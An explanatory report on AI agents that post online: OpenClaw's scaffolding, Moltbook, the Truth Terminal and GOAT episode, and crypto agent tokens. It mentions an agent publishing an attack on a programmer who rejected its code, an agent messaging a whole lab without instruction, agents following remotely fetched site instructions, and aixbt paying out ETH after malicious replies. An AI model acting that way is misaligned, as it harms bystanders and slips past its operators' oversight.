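# Autonomous AI agents as participants in online discourse

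## How an AI agent comes to hold an account and post on its own

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools and a memory, so that it can take many actions towards a goal without a prompt for each one. An agent account is an account on a public platform whose posts an agent writes and usually sends. Every agent has an operator, the person or organisation that sets it up, pays for it and can stop it. Since 2023, agents have promoted cryptocurrencies, raised money for charity, talked to each other on a network of their own and published an attack on a volunteer programmer. In February 2026, Jack Clark described parts of the internet filling up with "synthetic minds piloting social media accounts" in *Import AI 443*, a newsletter on AI research. This was his impression, and the way these accounts work makes them difficult to count.

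### The parts of an agent account

A language model on its own only produces text. It has no clock, no memory between conversations and no way to log in anywhere. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, gives it tools, memory and a schedule. One well-documented example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant by the developer Peter Steinberger. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) put its age at two months on 30 January 2026. By then it had already had two earlier names (Clawdbot and Moltbot) and had over 114,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The owner installs OpenClaw on a computer and talks to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The model usually runs elsewhere. According to guidance from Singapore's IMDA, the government body for media and digital technology, OpenClaw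 agents typically rely on an outside model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT.

Between runs, an OpenClaw agent is little more than a folder of plain text files. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by Bau Lab, a Northeastern University research group that keeps several of these agents, describes the main files. SOUL.md, the persona file, describes the agent's character and aims, and the software loads it every time the agent runs. The default version, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone" and encourages the agent to have opinions, disagree, and find things amusing or boring. The agent may rewrite the file if it tells the user. AGENTS.md holds operating rules, such as when to ask permission, and OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* advises operators to keep these rules separate from the persona. The agent's memory consists of dated daily notes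 and a shorter file, MEMORY.md, for whatever seems worth keeping.

Two more parts let the agent post unprompted. One is the heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at intervals. The other is a set of login credentials, often an API key, which is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to prove which account it is acting for. Any person or program that has the key can post as the account.

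### One post, from timer to publication

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, makes its joining instructions public. The owner sends the agent a link to an instruction file, which the agent downloads, and the agent then registers by submitting a name and a description. In version 1.7.0 of the file, the site returns an API key and a claim link, and the owner posts a message on X to confirm ownership. The agent also adds an entry to its own heartbeat checklist so that, once at least four hours have passed since its last visit, it fetches another page of instructions from Moltbook and follows them without further action from the owner.

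The timer wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation, so the agent skips the Moltbook entry on about seven of every eight wake-ups. Each time, OpenClaw sends the model a fixed message where a user's message would normally go, with instructions to read the checklist, follow it strictly and reply with a set code if nothing needs attention. If the model replies with only the code, the software discards it and the owner sees nothing. If no checklist exists, the run still goes ahead and the model decides what to do.

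Along with that message the model receives a great deal of other text. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, inspected the input of one Moltbook agent, Corvus. They measured it in tokens, the word fragments that models process:

- about 9,600 tokens of general system instructions
- 8,000 describing the available tools
- 3,430 of persona, memory and other configuration files
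- 3,750 recording the agent's dealings with Moltbook
- 500 of instructions from the site itself

That makes roughly 25,300 tokens before any post by another account comes in, and a typical post of 200 tokens adds less than 0.8 per cent. Dube and colleagues infer that an agent's files shape its posts far more than the conversation around it does. The inference is plausible, but token counts do not measure influence. A reply may depend mostly on the 200-token post it answers and hardly at all on 8,000 tokens of tool descriptions.

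The model then produces an output. In an agent, unlike in a chatbot, this output can be a tool call, a structured request such as "fetch this web address". The scaffold checks the request against the tool's specification, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which produces its next output. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* documentation describes the whole run, from receiving the message and assembling the input to generating output, using tools and saving the record.

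When an agent visits Moltbook, its first call fetches the site's current instructions, which in February 2026 included "upvote generously" and a preference for engaging with others over writing new posts. Another call fetches the feed, for instance the 25 most popular posts. The agent "decides" what to do about them only in the sense that the model's next output is an upvote, a comment, a new post or nothing. To make a new post, the agent sends the name of a community, a title, the text and its API key, and Moltbook publishes the post under the agent's name without anyone having read it.

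Last, the agent records the time of its visit, as the checklist instructs, and it may write more in its daily file. Dube and colleagues found that posts an agent read in the feed did not enter its long-term memory unless it wrote them down, so each visit was close to a first visit. But OpenClaw's documentation from July 2026 shows that heartbeats by then ran by default in the agent's main conversation, with its history, and that starting fresh each time was optional. How much an agent forgets therefore depends on the software version and settings. This forgetting can show up in an agent's posts. *Moltbook Anatomy*, altsoph's analysis of about 24,000 early posts, describes RosaBot, an agent that wrote of dying at the end of each session and becoming Rosa again by reading its memory file. RosaBot posted this in nearly the same words every few hours.

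A log from ChatBotKit, a different agent platform, shows the same steps up to the last one. The agent read the Moltbook feed and drafted a post mocking the feed's most popular genre, but the site blocked the post, only because the owner had not finished linking an account. The agent saved the draft for later.

Other companies have built the same pattern into their products. OpenAI's *Automations* documentation describes "heartbeat-style" wake-ups for Codex, its coding agent. Anthropic added scheduled tasks to its Cowork agent on 25 February 2026, but at launch they ran only while the user's computer was awake and the app was open (Willison, 2026). Hermes, an agent program from Nous Research, can import an OpenClaw user's SOUL.md and memory files.

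### How much a human does

Human involvement in a post can range from writing it to never seeing it. Four levels cover most of the range.

| Level | Who composes the post | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | A human writes; the model improves the wording | The human |
| Approved | The agent drafts | A human, after reading the draft |
| Watched | The agent | The agent, while a human follows and can step in |
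| Unwatched | The agent | The agent, with nobody following |

The level of autonomy applies to individual posts, since it can vary within one account. Moltbook's instruction file lists requests that an owner can make at any time, such as a post about the day's work. An agent might fulfil one of these requests at noon while its owner watches, then post again at three in the morning because a timer went off.

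Some organisations fix the level by rule. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, offers its projects a rule under which an agent may write text for public channels but a person must send it, which is the approved level. OpenClaw's defaults used to be close to that. In July 2026, under OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, the agent had to ask before sending emails, tweets or public posts. By November, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* let the agent send any post the user had asked for, and required it to ask only before public actions the user had not requested. A large class of posts therefore no longer needed approval. It is debatable, however, which posts a user has asked for. For example, an owner who told an agent in March to join Moltbook may or may not have requested what it posts there in April. OpenClaw's *Automation* page describes "standing orders", which give an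 agent permanent authority over a defined programme of work and would settle the matter if the operator wrote them carefully.

All these rules are sentences in a prompt. A model will usually follow them, but the prompt can't enforce them. OpenClaw also supports hooks, small programs that can inspect an outgoing message and cancel it even if the model ignores the rules, but an operator has to install them.

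Readers can't see how a post was produced. The ownership message on X shows that a person has claimed a Moltbook agent, but not who wrote any given post. In early February 2026, Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz obtained credentials that would have let an outsider pose as any agent on the site, and Fortune (2026) reported that there was no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or a person. Attributing a post therefore depends on the logs, drafts and persona file history that the operator can provide. "Unwatched" is the hardest level to prove because it requires evidence that nobody was watching the agent.

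### What an agent's "goals" are

People who write about what an agent "wants" can mean at least three different things. The simplest is the goal the operator assigned, such as keeping an inbox in order, raising money for a charity, or promoting a token. In OpenClaw, this goal is written in a chat message or a workspace file, where anyone with access can read it.

Sub-goals are the steps an agent chooses on the way to its goal. When the Bau Lab's agents needed email, they installed a program that connects to the Proton Mail service, configured it and wrote down the procedure. The lab says nobody told them how. One of them, Mira, then sent an introduction to everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop. The evidence for the Mira story is weak, because it comes from profiles written by the agents or their human collaborators, who may have embellished it. Still, Mira seems to have messaged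 strangers without its operator having ordered or forbidden it, and this kind of act matters once agents have accounts.

A disposition, strictly speaking, is a tendency that comes from a model's training and shows across different instructions. It need not involve any aim. A persona file can produce behaviour that looks the same from outside, and training and persona files probably both contributed to the anxious posts about memory and death on Moltbook. OpenClaw's default files describe an agent that wakes up fresh each session and persists only through its notes, and a model trained on a vast amount of human writing about mortality continues from that description. In another post, an agent compared checking the safety of software add-ons to the Islamic practice of authenticating hadith, sayings that tradition attributes to Muhammad, by their chain of transmission. Dube and colleagues found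 no source for that comparison in any identity file and attributed it to training. Running the same model with a different persona file, or the same file with a different model, would separate the two influences. Dube and colleagues propose the first kind of experiment, with SOUL.md shortened or rotated, but had not run it, so their causal account is based on reading the inputs.

The same post can come from any of these. An agent may praise a token because its operator told it to, because it chose the token as a way to raise money for something else, or because its underlying model tends to praise whatever comes up. Moltbook's own instructions don't fit neatly into any of these categories. The operator chose to connect the agent, but the site's owner writes the instructions the agent fetches every four hours and can change them at any time, which was Willison's main worry.

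### Scripted bots and the 4chan experiment

Automated accounts are much older than language models. A scripted bot posts text that its programmer wrote, or fills in a template, whenever a rule applies. A typical one announces every earthquake above a certain magnitude. Someone who reads the bot's code can predict every kind of post it will make, but an agent's files give only a rough idea of what it will post, and its posts can surprise even its operator.

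In 2022, the machine-learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on 134.5 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan, then ran it there, first as one bot and later as ten. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reported that the bots posted 30,000 times over two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of all posts on the board. Users argued over whether they were dealing with a bot, a team or a government agent. Blank posts gave the bots away. The model had learned to imitate posts that contained only a picture, but it could not attach pictures. After Kilcher withdrew the bots, users kept accusing each other of being bots.

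Unlike scripts, Kilcher's bots composed new sentences that suited the conversation. They had no tools except posting, kept no notes and pursued no goal from one post to the next. Their character came entirely from training, so changing it would have required retraining the model. An OpenClaw operator can change an agent's character by editing a paragraph. An OpenClaw agent can also look up the person it is answering, email them and return to the subject the next day.

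### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- **March 2023:** Toran Bruce Richards releases Auto-GPT, an early program that runs GPT-4 in a loop towards a goal.
- **September 2023:** Meta announces AI characters with their own Facebook and Instagram profiles.
- **June 2024:** Truth Terminal, an agent account by Andy Ayrey, begins posting on X.
- **October 2024:** Truth Terminal promotes GOAT, a memecoin (a cryptocurrency token with a joke behind it and no product or income).
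- **January 2025:** Meta deletes AI character profiles after public criticism.
- **April 2025:** The AI Village, a long-running field experiment, starts with agents raising money for charity.
- **November 2025:** Steinberger releases the software that becomes OpenClaw.
- **January 2026:** Matt Schlicht opens Moltbook.
- **February 2026:** An agent called MJ Rathbun publishes an attack on a software maintainer who rejected its code.
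- **March 2026:** Meta buys Moltbook.
- **July to November 2026:** OpenClaw drops its default rule that agents ask before every public post.

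## The Truth Terminal account and the GOAT token

Truth Terminal is an X account that posts the output of a language model. Andy Ayrey, a web designer and consultant in New Zealand, trained the model and launched the account in June 2024. Four months later the account endorsed GOAT, a memecoin inspired by its posts, and the coin's market value eventually passed $1 billion. An anonymous person created the coin, and other people gave the bot tokens worth about a million dollars. Ayrey controlled the account and set up its wallet, though news stories credited the bot with making itself a millionaire.

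### Training on a joke religion

The project grew out of Ayrey's experiment Infinite Backrooms. In March 2024 he wrote a script that made two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus model talk to each other indefinitely, and he put the conversations on a website. According to Pirate Wires, an online magazine that interviewed him in 2025, one copy had a prompt full of ideas about self-awareness and the other had a prompt to simulate a computer. Ayrey says that roughly a third of about 9,000 conversations drifted towards Hindu, Taoist or Buddhist ideas. In one conversation, the two copies invented a religion around "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early web. Ayrey found this funny, and in April he released a mock-academic paper on the new religion with Claude as co-author.

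Ayrey only prompted the Claude models, but he fine-tuned Truth Terminal, meaning he trained the model further on text he had chosen. He started from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download and modify. He wanted a copy of himself that could keep Claude talking. But a coding mistake filled the training data with moments when Claude had refused to go along with something he said, so the model came out much cruder than Ayrey himself.

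Sources differ on the training data. Ayrey put it at "maybe 500 megabytes" in an interview for the research group CIP (Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*). *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events posted on the forum LessWrong, describes it as about 500 Backrooms conversations plus the goatse paper. Several sources name the model as Llama 3.1, but Meta released that version in late July 2024, so the Truth Terminal account must have started on an earlier one.

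The goatse paper's presence in the training data explains a lot of what followed, since a model trained on it was likely to bring up goatse sooner or later. The account posted for three weeks without mentioning goatse, then took up the subject on 8 July after a user's question contained the words "deep shitposts". The LessWrong reconstruction therefore compares it to a sleeper agent, a model that hides some behaviour until a trigger releases it. The pattern doesn't require a hidden trigger, however. Ayrey was screening the model's posts at the time, so the three quiet weeks may partly reflect his choices.

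### The $50,000 grant

The account's first post, on 17 June 2024, announced that it was online and "ready to dispense truths". The scaffold gave the model an imitation command line with a command for posting to Twitter, the old name for X. The accompanying text told the model to keep returning to Twitter and described the posting command as the model's best friend. The model's eagerness to post therefore came at least partly from its instructions.

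On 8 July, Ayrey shared the model's answer when asked what it would do with $5 million. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, reposted it with the words "FREE @truth_terminal" and began to bargain publicly with the account. Squiffs' *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* reports that the account asked for $10,000 to $15,000 for "ai tunings", $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security, its own processor, and a token of appreciation for its creator. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* dates Andreessen's payment to 9 July.

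Ayrey had created the Bitcoin wallet that received the money. Andreessen later described the arrangement on his firm's podcast, and ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024) contains a translated transcript. He said Ayrey made the wallet because the model had been writing as though it already owned one. Of the $50,000, $1,000 went to Ayrey for building a tool that let the model generate images. Andreessen also acknowledged that the grant amounted to sending money to Ayrey, although he had negotiated it with the bot.

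Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, a timeline from a cryptocurrency news site, guesses that Ayrey nudged the account towards Andreessen. The order of events gives this guess little support, since Andreessen made the first public move, in response to a post from Ayrey's own account.

### The coin and the wallet

The account and other users were discussing tokens well before GOAT existed. While bargaining with Andreessen, the account had suggested a token that only people who engaged with it could buy, and users began replying to it more in the hope of qualifying. Hundreds of people spent the summer promoting their own coins to it.

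The LessWrong reconstruction gives times for the key events, but not the time zone. At 10:11 p.m. on 10 October, the account posted about an imaginary new species, Goatseus Maximus. At 11:17 p.m. a user tagged it in a post about a new coin of that name, with the ticker GOAT. At 1:16 the next morning, Ayrey asked the account whether it endorsed the coin and would buy any. Twelve minutes later it answered that it endorsed the coin.

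The press often left out Ayrey's question. The Information reported that the bot hyped the coin without any prompting from him, and Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* described an "apparently independent choice". If the reconstructed order of events is correct, the account endorsed the coin in reply to a direct question from its operator, and the question suggested the answer. Squiffs adds that people who had already bought GOAT coaxed the account into discussing it. In one endorsement, the account called the coin "a funny meme that has people excited".

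Nobody has publicly identified the coin's creator, who launched it on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a token on the Solana blockchain in a few clicks. McGrath's *Solana soars 19% thanks to an AI memecoin frenzy* (2024) describes Pump.fun itself as the "anonymous developer". Ayrey denied any part in the launch, according to DL News in *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*. His small holding is consistent with the denial, since memecoin creators often keep a large share, but a creator can also hide tokens in other wallets.

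| Date | Market value of GOAT | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2024 | $4,000 at launch | Squiffs |
| 14 October | over $150 million | Protos |
| 17 October | $300 million | DL News |
| 24 October | $722 million | McGrath |
| Later peak | $1.3 billion | Pirate Wires |

Market value here means the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. It does not measure how much money buyers have put in or how much holders could take out, because a few small purchases can raise the price of every token, and a large holder who tried to sell would push the price back down.

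The account's own wallet contained about 1.93 million GOAT, according to the philosopher Seth Lazar in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024). This made the account a millionaire on paper when the price reached $0.52. Lazar's prices imply that about a billion tokens existed, so the wallet held roughly 0.2 per cent of them. Ayrey reported holding another 1.25 million, worth over $800,000 in late October. Blockworks put the two holdings together at about 0.3 per cent of the supply, all of it received as gifts. Headlines about an AI that had made hundreds of millions of dollars therefore overstated the amount by a factor of about 500.

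On 15 October, Andreessen said he had nothing to do with GOAT and owned none of it. He and his partner repeated this on the podcast a week later and called the coin worthless in itself. Their summary of the episode, *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), nevertheless describes the grant as sparking the bot's ambition to launch a token, which eventually led to GOAT. It also describes the account as an "autonomous chatbot" that produces its content independently.

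### What Ayrey selected

The model almost certainly wrote the posts. In ChainCatcher's transcript of the podcast, Andreessen's partner Ben Horowitz recalls messaging Ayrey privately for months and half suspecting that a gifted comedian was behind the account. Ayrey sent both men conversation logs, which Andreessen said led him to believe the model did write this way. Such logs are good evidence of authorship, but these came from Ayrey, who had the most reason to want the two investors convinced.

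It is less clear how the posts reached X. In July 2024, Ayrey wrote that "there's no unsupervised posting yet", according to Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* (2024). That puts the account at the approved level, where an agent drafts posts and a person sends them. By October, the descriptions conflict. Blockworks reported that Ayrey approved the posts. Lazar wrote that the model could post anything, except that Ayrey filtered out racism and chose which posts it replied to. DL News reported that Ayrey monitored the account and had deleted only two posts, both showing the original goatse picture. The deletions imply that at least some posts went out before he intervened, as on a watched account. That autumn, the account was probably between the approved and watched levels, and it may have moved back and forth.

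Ayrey told Agnew that he "select[s] branches", which does not quite fit either level. The model produces several continuations of a text, and he picks one for it to continue from. The model still writes every word, but the choice can change an account's character a great deal. Suppose that one continuation in ten mentions goatse. If Ayrey looks at ten continuations each time, at least one will mention it in about 65 per cent of cases (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An operator who always picks that one would turn an occasional theme into a dominant one. How far this happened with Truth Terminal would depend on how many branches Ayrey looked at and what was in the ones he rejected.

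Ayrey's control also had limits. Once GOAT took off, coin promoters flooded the account with messages, and Ayrey complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling". The promoters' messages were steering the model, so he could no longer avoid the subject by choosing between branches. He could only change the input or stop posting. In one case the account tweeted about a token because someone had threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced its dealings with cryptocurrency accounts.

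### Ayrey as operator or as proxy

Ayrey told Agnew that the model had persuaded him, through its humour and "stickiness", to act on its behalf, which almost reverses the usual relation between an operator and a program. He was unsure whether the agent in the story was the model, the bot that he steered through its branches, or the ideas themselves, which had led strangers to make coins about them. He leaned towards the ideas, saying that a large body of text comes to life when someone trains a model on it and that "the stories themselves have agency".

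The model's output did cause Ayrey to do things, including building it a wallet and an image tool. This doesn't show that the model wanted him to do them, just as a novel that leads a reader to quit a job didn't want that outcome. In the same interview, Ayrey warned against treating language models as if they had souls, and said that Truth Terminal "speaks like a teenage boy, but it reasons like a toddler". That description is hard to reconcile with a campaign to recruit a human assistant. Pirate Wires describes him as committed to "the bit" of treating the AI as sovereign, which suggests that his talk of persuasion is partly performance.

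Lazar's reading, from 25 October 2024, is more careful but keeps the reversal. He accepted that the account was far from wholly autonomous and that a person had made the coin, but he described Ayrey as the agent's own agent, a proxy who consults the model and acts for it. Consistent with this, Ayrey held the wallet on the model's behalf and had written that he planned to give it legal authority over the money. Lazar also saw the episode as a warning about how automated accounts might affect each other. Swarms of bots already scanned X for popular memes and promoted coins based on them. Another AI account, Fi, had a coin in its honour and had talked with Truth Terminal shortly before a user offered Truth Terminal some GOAT. No one designed that sequence, and Lazar doubted that anyone could have predicted it by studying a single account.

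Calling Ayrey a "proxy" overstates Truth Terminal's control over him, though. A person can normally instruct and dismiss their proxy. Truth Terminal could do neither, while Ayrey could retrain it, decline to post its output or turn it off. Lazar himself noted that people who tried to trick the model into sending them money were wasting their time, because it could act only through Ayrey.

In January 2025, Ayrey set up a foundation that lets the AI enter into contracts with the help of human custodians, who can presumably refuse. Pirate Wires called the foundation a step towards legal personhood. Truth Terminal had also begun offering Ayrey all its memecoin money. By then the account had about a quarter of a million followers, and Ayrey's research lab, Upward Spiral, was using it in work on training models towards "pro-social" values.

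Sceptics included Protos, which called the story fake news that traders believed because it confirmed their hopes and fears about AI. Protos said that Andreessen knew he was giving money to a person, and that he and Ayrey both played up the bot's independence for an audience. It argued that Ayrey owned the project, could change its code or end it at any time, and carried whatever legal duties came with promoting an asset. Protos is right that Ayrey had control, and Andreessen's remark about sending money to Ayrey supports this. Protos's description of Ayrey as a brilliant storyteller managing a character is harder to reconcile with the flood of coin posts in October, which he complained about and had to build a filter to contain.

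### Moving a price without a plan

The strongest evidence that the account's posts could move prices comes from two coins. GOAT rose from $4,000 to $19 million in its first phase, while the bot was drawing attention to it. On 21 October, according to the LessWrong reconstruction, the account briefly endorsed a different coin, Russell, which rose by 30 per cent within hours. The second case is useful because Russell had no comparable legend behind it, but memecoins often swing that much without an endorsement.

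GOAT also had other sources of publicity. On 15 October, an X account with a large following among people worried about AI posted that Andreessen's money had helped an AI to spawn a coin worth $150 million. Many readers took this to mean that the AI had created the coin, and the price jumped. The Defiant's *GOAT Token Sparks Innovation in the Memecoin Trenches* reported that the price rose a further 75 per cent in the 24 hours after Andreessen's podcast. AI-themed coins were rising together by then, and Fartcoin, another token inspired by Truth Terminal's posts, later reached a higher peak than GOAT. The endorsement probably mattered most in the first few days. Solana's public ledger records every trade, and comparing prices in the minutes before and after 1:28 a.m. would give much better evidence than the daily values in the press.

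GOAT's price also depended on whether people believed an AI was writing the account's posts. It once plummeted because someone noticed a spelling mistake in a post and concluded that a human had written it, although language models make spelling mistakes too. Buyers wanted a coin endorsed by an AI, so doubt about the author was enough to make them sell.

The account's actions don't show that the model planned to make money from GOAT, although a person who did the same things would look like a promoter with a scheme. In July the account said it wanted funds and proposed launching a token. In October it wrote that it would keep posting about Goatseus Maximus until it manifested into existence, and a coin with that name appeared within about an hour. The account then endorsed the coin and received a share.

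But the model had made many other proposals, including making a film, planting forests and living beside a stream with its own server farm, and most came to nothing. With so many proposals, one that resembles later events is weak evidence of foresight. Sales of the July token were also to be restricted to people who engaged with the account, whereas anyone could buy GOAT. The people and bots around the account routinely turned popular phrases into coins, so any catchy post was likely to result in one, whatever the model's aims.

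Evidence of planning would have to come from the model itself, either from logs in which it reasoned that a new word would attract a coin or from repeated runs in which it changed its approach when coins failed to appear. The LessWrong reconstruction calls the episode proof that AI can "successfully manipulate markets", but manipulation usually implies an intention to move the price. The record shows a model trained on goatse jokes, an operator who asked it about a goatse coin, and traders who were waiting for it to endorse one.

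## AI agents as influencers in cryptocurrency markets

The rise of GOAT suggested a way to pay for an agent. A language model costs money every time it runs, and in October 2024 Blockworks pointed out that AI attracted a lot of attention but earned little, whereas memecoins turn attention into money. Over the next few months, developers launched agent accounts with their own tokens. An account's posts draw buyers, and the operator earns from trading fees, the tokens it holds, or both. Most of the larger tokens peaked around January 2025. They then lost 93 per cent of their value on average, according to *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), a study of crypto projects that advertise AI investment agents.

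### How a token pays for an agent

Virtuals Protocol is a platform where anyone can create an agent together with a token. Forkast gives the cost as 100 VIRTUAL, the platform's own currency. Virtuals issues a billion tokens for the new agent, and people buy them on a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price with each purchase. Once buyers have put in about 42,000 VIRTUAL, the token moves to a pool on Uniswap, an automated exchange. Trades carry a 1 per cent tax, of which the agent's creator gets 70 per cent and Virtuals gets 30. (According to Blockworks, Virtuals used to keep all the fees from the bonding curve stage.)

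Suppose an agent's token trades at one cent, which makes the billion tokens worth $10 million on paper, and people trade $1 million worth in a day. The tax is $10,000, of which the operator gets $7,000 and Virtuals gets $3,000. The operator earns this whether traders are rushing to buy or to sell.

Suppose the operator also holds 5 per cent of the supply, 50 million tokens, which it bought at a tenth of a cent each for $50,000. At one cent each, they are worth $500,000. If a post raises the price by 20 per cent, the operator gains another $100,000 on paper, as much as it would earn from two weeks of fees.

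Cashing in is harder because selling lowers the price. A standard Uniswap pool holds two currencies and sets the price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Suppose the pool contains 50 million of the agent's tokens and $500,000 worth of VIRTUAL, matching the one-cent price. If the operator sells all 50 million of its tokens, the pool's token side doubles to 100 million, so the other side must halve to $250,000. Ignoring fees, the operator receives $250,000 worth of VIRTUAL, which is half the paper value but still five times what it paid. Everyone else's tokens lose 75 per cent of their value as the price falls to a quarter of a cent. An operator who plans to sell has a strong reason to keep the agent posting, because the posts can attract new buyers, who add VIRTUAL to the pool.

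Virtuals also had a less speculative plan. In an early and favourable account, the research firm Four Pillars described agents that would earn money in games and chat apps and use it to buy back and destroy their own tokens, which should support the price. It conceded that the agents were not yet earning this revenue and that most users had come for the launches.

### Luna and aixbt

Luna, the first agent on Virtuals, is an animated pop singer. The character already had a large TikTok following when it first posted on X on 15 October 2024, and Backpack dates the LUNA token to the next day. By January 2025 Luna had more than 950,000 followers on TikTok and 50,000 on X, according to the interview show When Shift Happens (2025). It streamed around the clock, answered people on X and paid its audience in the token it was promoting, by sending LUNA to users who put a wallet address in their profiles.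 A promotional profile by Solana Compass says Luna also bought pictures from another agent at $1 each and worked as a social media intern for the company Story Protocol. The profile also gives an income of $1.2 million a month from fans' tips, which is hard to believe without financial records.

The aixbt account, which started in November 2024, writes market commentary by scanning what traders are saying and naming tokens that seem to be catching on. People who hold enough of its own token get access to a more detailed service. The account had about 457,000 followers on X in October 2025, according to Cyberscope. The token peaked at $0.95 on 16 January 2025, according to CoinMarketCap's *aixbt price*, which valued the whole supply at nearly $950 million. In August 2026 the token traded at $0.02, and the supply was worth $20.6 million.

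On 18 March 2025 the aixbt agent sent about 55 ETH, then worth some $100,000, to a stranger. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the agent had responded to two "malicious replies", which sounds as if someone had talked it into paying. It also reports that the account's maintainer, who goes by 0rxbt, insisted that nobody had manipulated the agent and that the attacker had got into its control dashboard. Both accounts can be true if the attacker used the dashboard to feed the agent the replies. The token, already about 90 per cent below its peak, fell by more than 21 per cent that day. Because the payment left the agent's own wallet in the normal way, the blockchain record does not show whether it was a theft through the dashboard or a payment that the agent or its operator chose to make.

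### ai16z, Zerebro and Fartcoin

The ai16z project began on 24 October 2024 as an investment fund whose manager was supposed to be an AI version of Marc Andreessen, the investor who had given Truth Terminal its grant. Token holders could send the agent investment tips. The agent would track how much each tip would have earned and give more weight to people with good records or large holdings. The fund's page described it as "fully managed" by the agent, but launch notes from ai16z (2024) placed autonomous trading "in the near future". Two days later, ai16z (2024) listed three stages: testing the equipment, trading with pretend money, and then trading with real assets.

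Protos reported in *Marc Andreessen's crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* that people were making the trades in the meantime, and that most of the fund's assets were another token made by its founder, Shaw Walters. This did not seem to deter buyers of the fund's own token. Its total value approached $100 million after the real Andreessen mentioned the project on X, and Yu and colleagues put its peak at $2.7 billion on 9 January 2025. The fund's holdings never exceeded $23 million, less than a hundredth of the token's peak value, so buyers were mostly paying for something other than the fund's trading results, perhaps the software. Walters's team had published the code as an open-source framework, Eliza, which many other developers used to build agents.

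The project renamed itself ElizaOS in January 2025, after Andreessen's firm complained about the name, and replaced its token later that year. An investor sued in April 2026, alleging that humans ran the supposedly autonomous agent and that the new token diluted existing holders (Claim Depot, *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*). The supply grew from 1.1 billion to 11 billion tokens, and only 60 per cent of the new tokens went to holders of the old ones. If that is right, someone who owned 1 per cent of the project before the exchange owned 0.6 per cent after it. Walters called the claim "ridiculous" but settled by handing over the project's remaining money (The Block, *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation*, 2026), so no court ruled on how autonomous the agent was.

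Zerebro, another AI project with a token on Solana, also led to a lawsuit. According to ABA Journal's *Crypto founder who allegedly staged his death*, a proposed class action accuses its two founders of promoting AI technology that did not exist, secretly controlling the token supply and trading in the token without telling buyers. It also alleges that one of them staged his own death as the price collapsed. If the claim about secret trading is true, the token's price history is weak evidence of how persuasive Zerebro's agent was.

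Fartcoin had the weakest connection to an agent. A chatbot came up with the idea, and an unidentified person launched the coin on Pump.fun in October 2024. By 19 December it was worth more than $1 billion, as McGrath (2024) reported in *Ew*. It nearly doubled in a week when memecoins in general were falling sharply, so a general rally can't explain that rise. Promotion by an agent isn't needed to explain it either. The joke was easy to understand, people spread it on social media, and a late-night television host had picked it up on 18 December.

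### Whether the posts move prices

Most of the evidence on AI agents' market influence comes from traders and crypto news sites, and nearly all of it concerns aixbt. Khemani (2025) followed the account for about a month and concluded in *Analyzing the performance, technical features and potential value accumulation path* that its posts raised prices, mainly those of AI tokens worth less than $100 million. This is plausible for small tokens, since a few thousand dollars can move the price in a shallow liquidity pool.

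An agent that can move a token's price does not necessarily pick tokens well. BeInCrypto counted 416 tokens that aixbt had promoted and found that 48 per cent had gained, with an average return of 19 per cent across all of them. The winners must have risen a lot to produce that average. If the other 52 per cent lost 30 per cent each, for example, the winners would have had to gain about 72 per cent on average. A follower who missed a few of the best picks could easily have lost money. One trader put $100 into each new token that aixbt mentioned favourably. CryptoRank reports that most of these trades made a short-term profit, but that the gains coincided with early rallies in the tokens.

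That coincidence is a problem for all of these figures. If a token rises by 15 per cent in the hour after an aixbt post, while similar tokens rise by 5 per cent, subtracting the general rally leaves 10 points to explain. The post may have caused them, but so may buying by the operator at the same moment, or by other traders who had noticed the token first. The last possibility is serious because aixbt looks for tokens that are already moving, so its posts would appear to predict prices even if nobody read them. Its entry in an agent registry, HOL's *Agent Profile aixbt*, lists "community buzz" and "on-chain momentum" among the signals it uses.

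Public ledgers provide only partial evidence of an agent's influence on the market. They record each purchase to the minute but identify the buyer only by a wallet address, and an operator can use any number of wallets. An experiment would provide better evidence. The agent could list tokens it was ready to recommend, post about a random half of them, and compare the two halves. Any operator could do this easily, but one whose income depends on the agent's reputation has little reason to.

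Related research makes it more plausible that AI agents affect cryptocurrency prices, but doesn't measure that effect. In *Twitter-Based Attention and the Cross-Section of Cryptocurrency Returns*, Maître, Pugachyov and Weigert compared each cryptocurrency's daily number of tweets with its 30-day average, using data from 2018 to 2022. Cryptocurrencies that drew unusually many tweets tended to have higher returns that day and the next. However, the data predate the agent accounts, and news may have both drawn the tweets and raised the prices.

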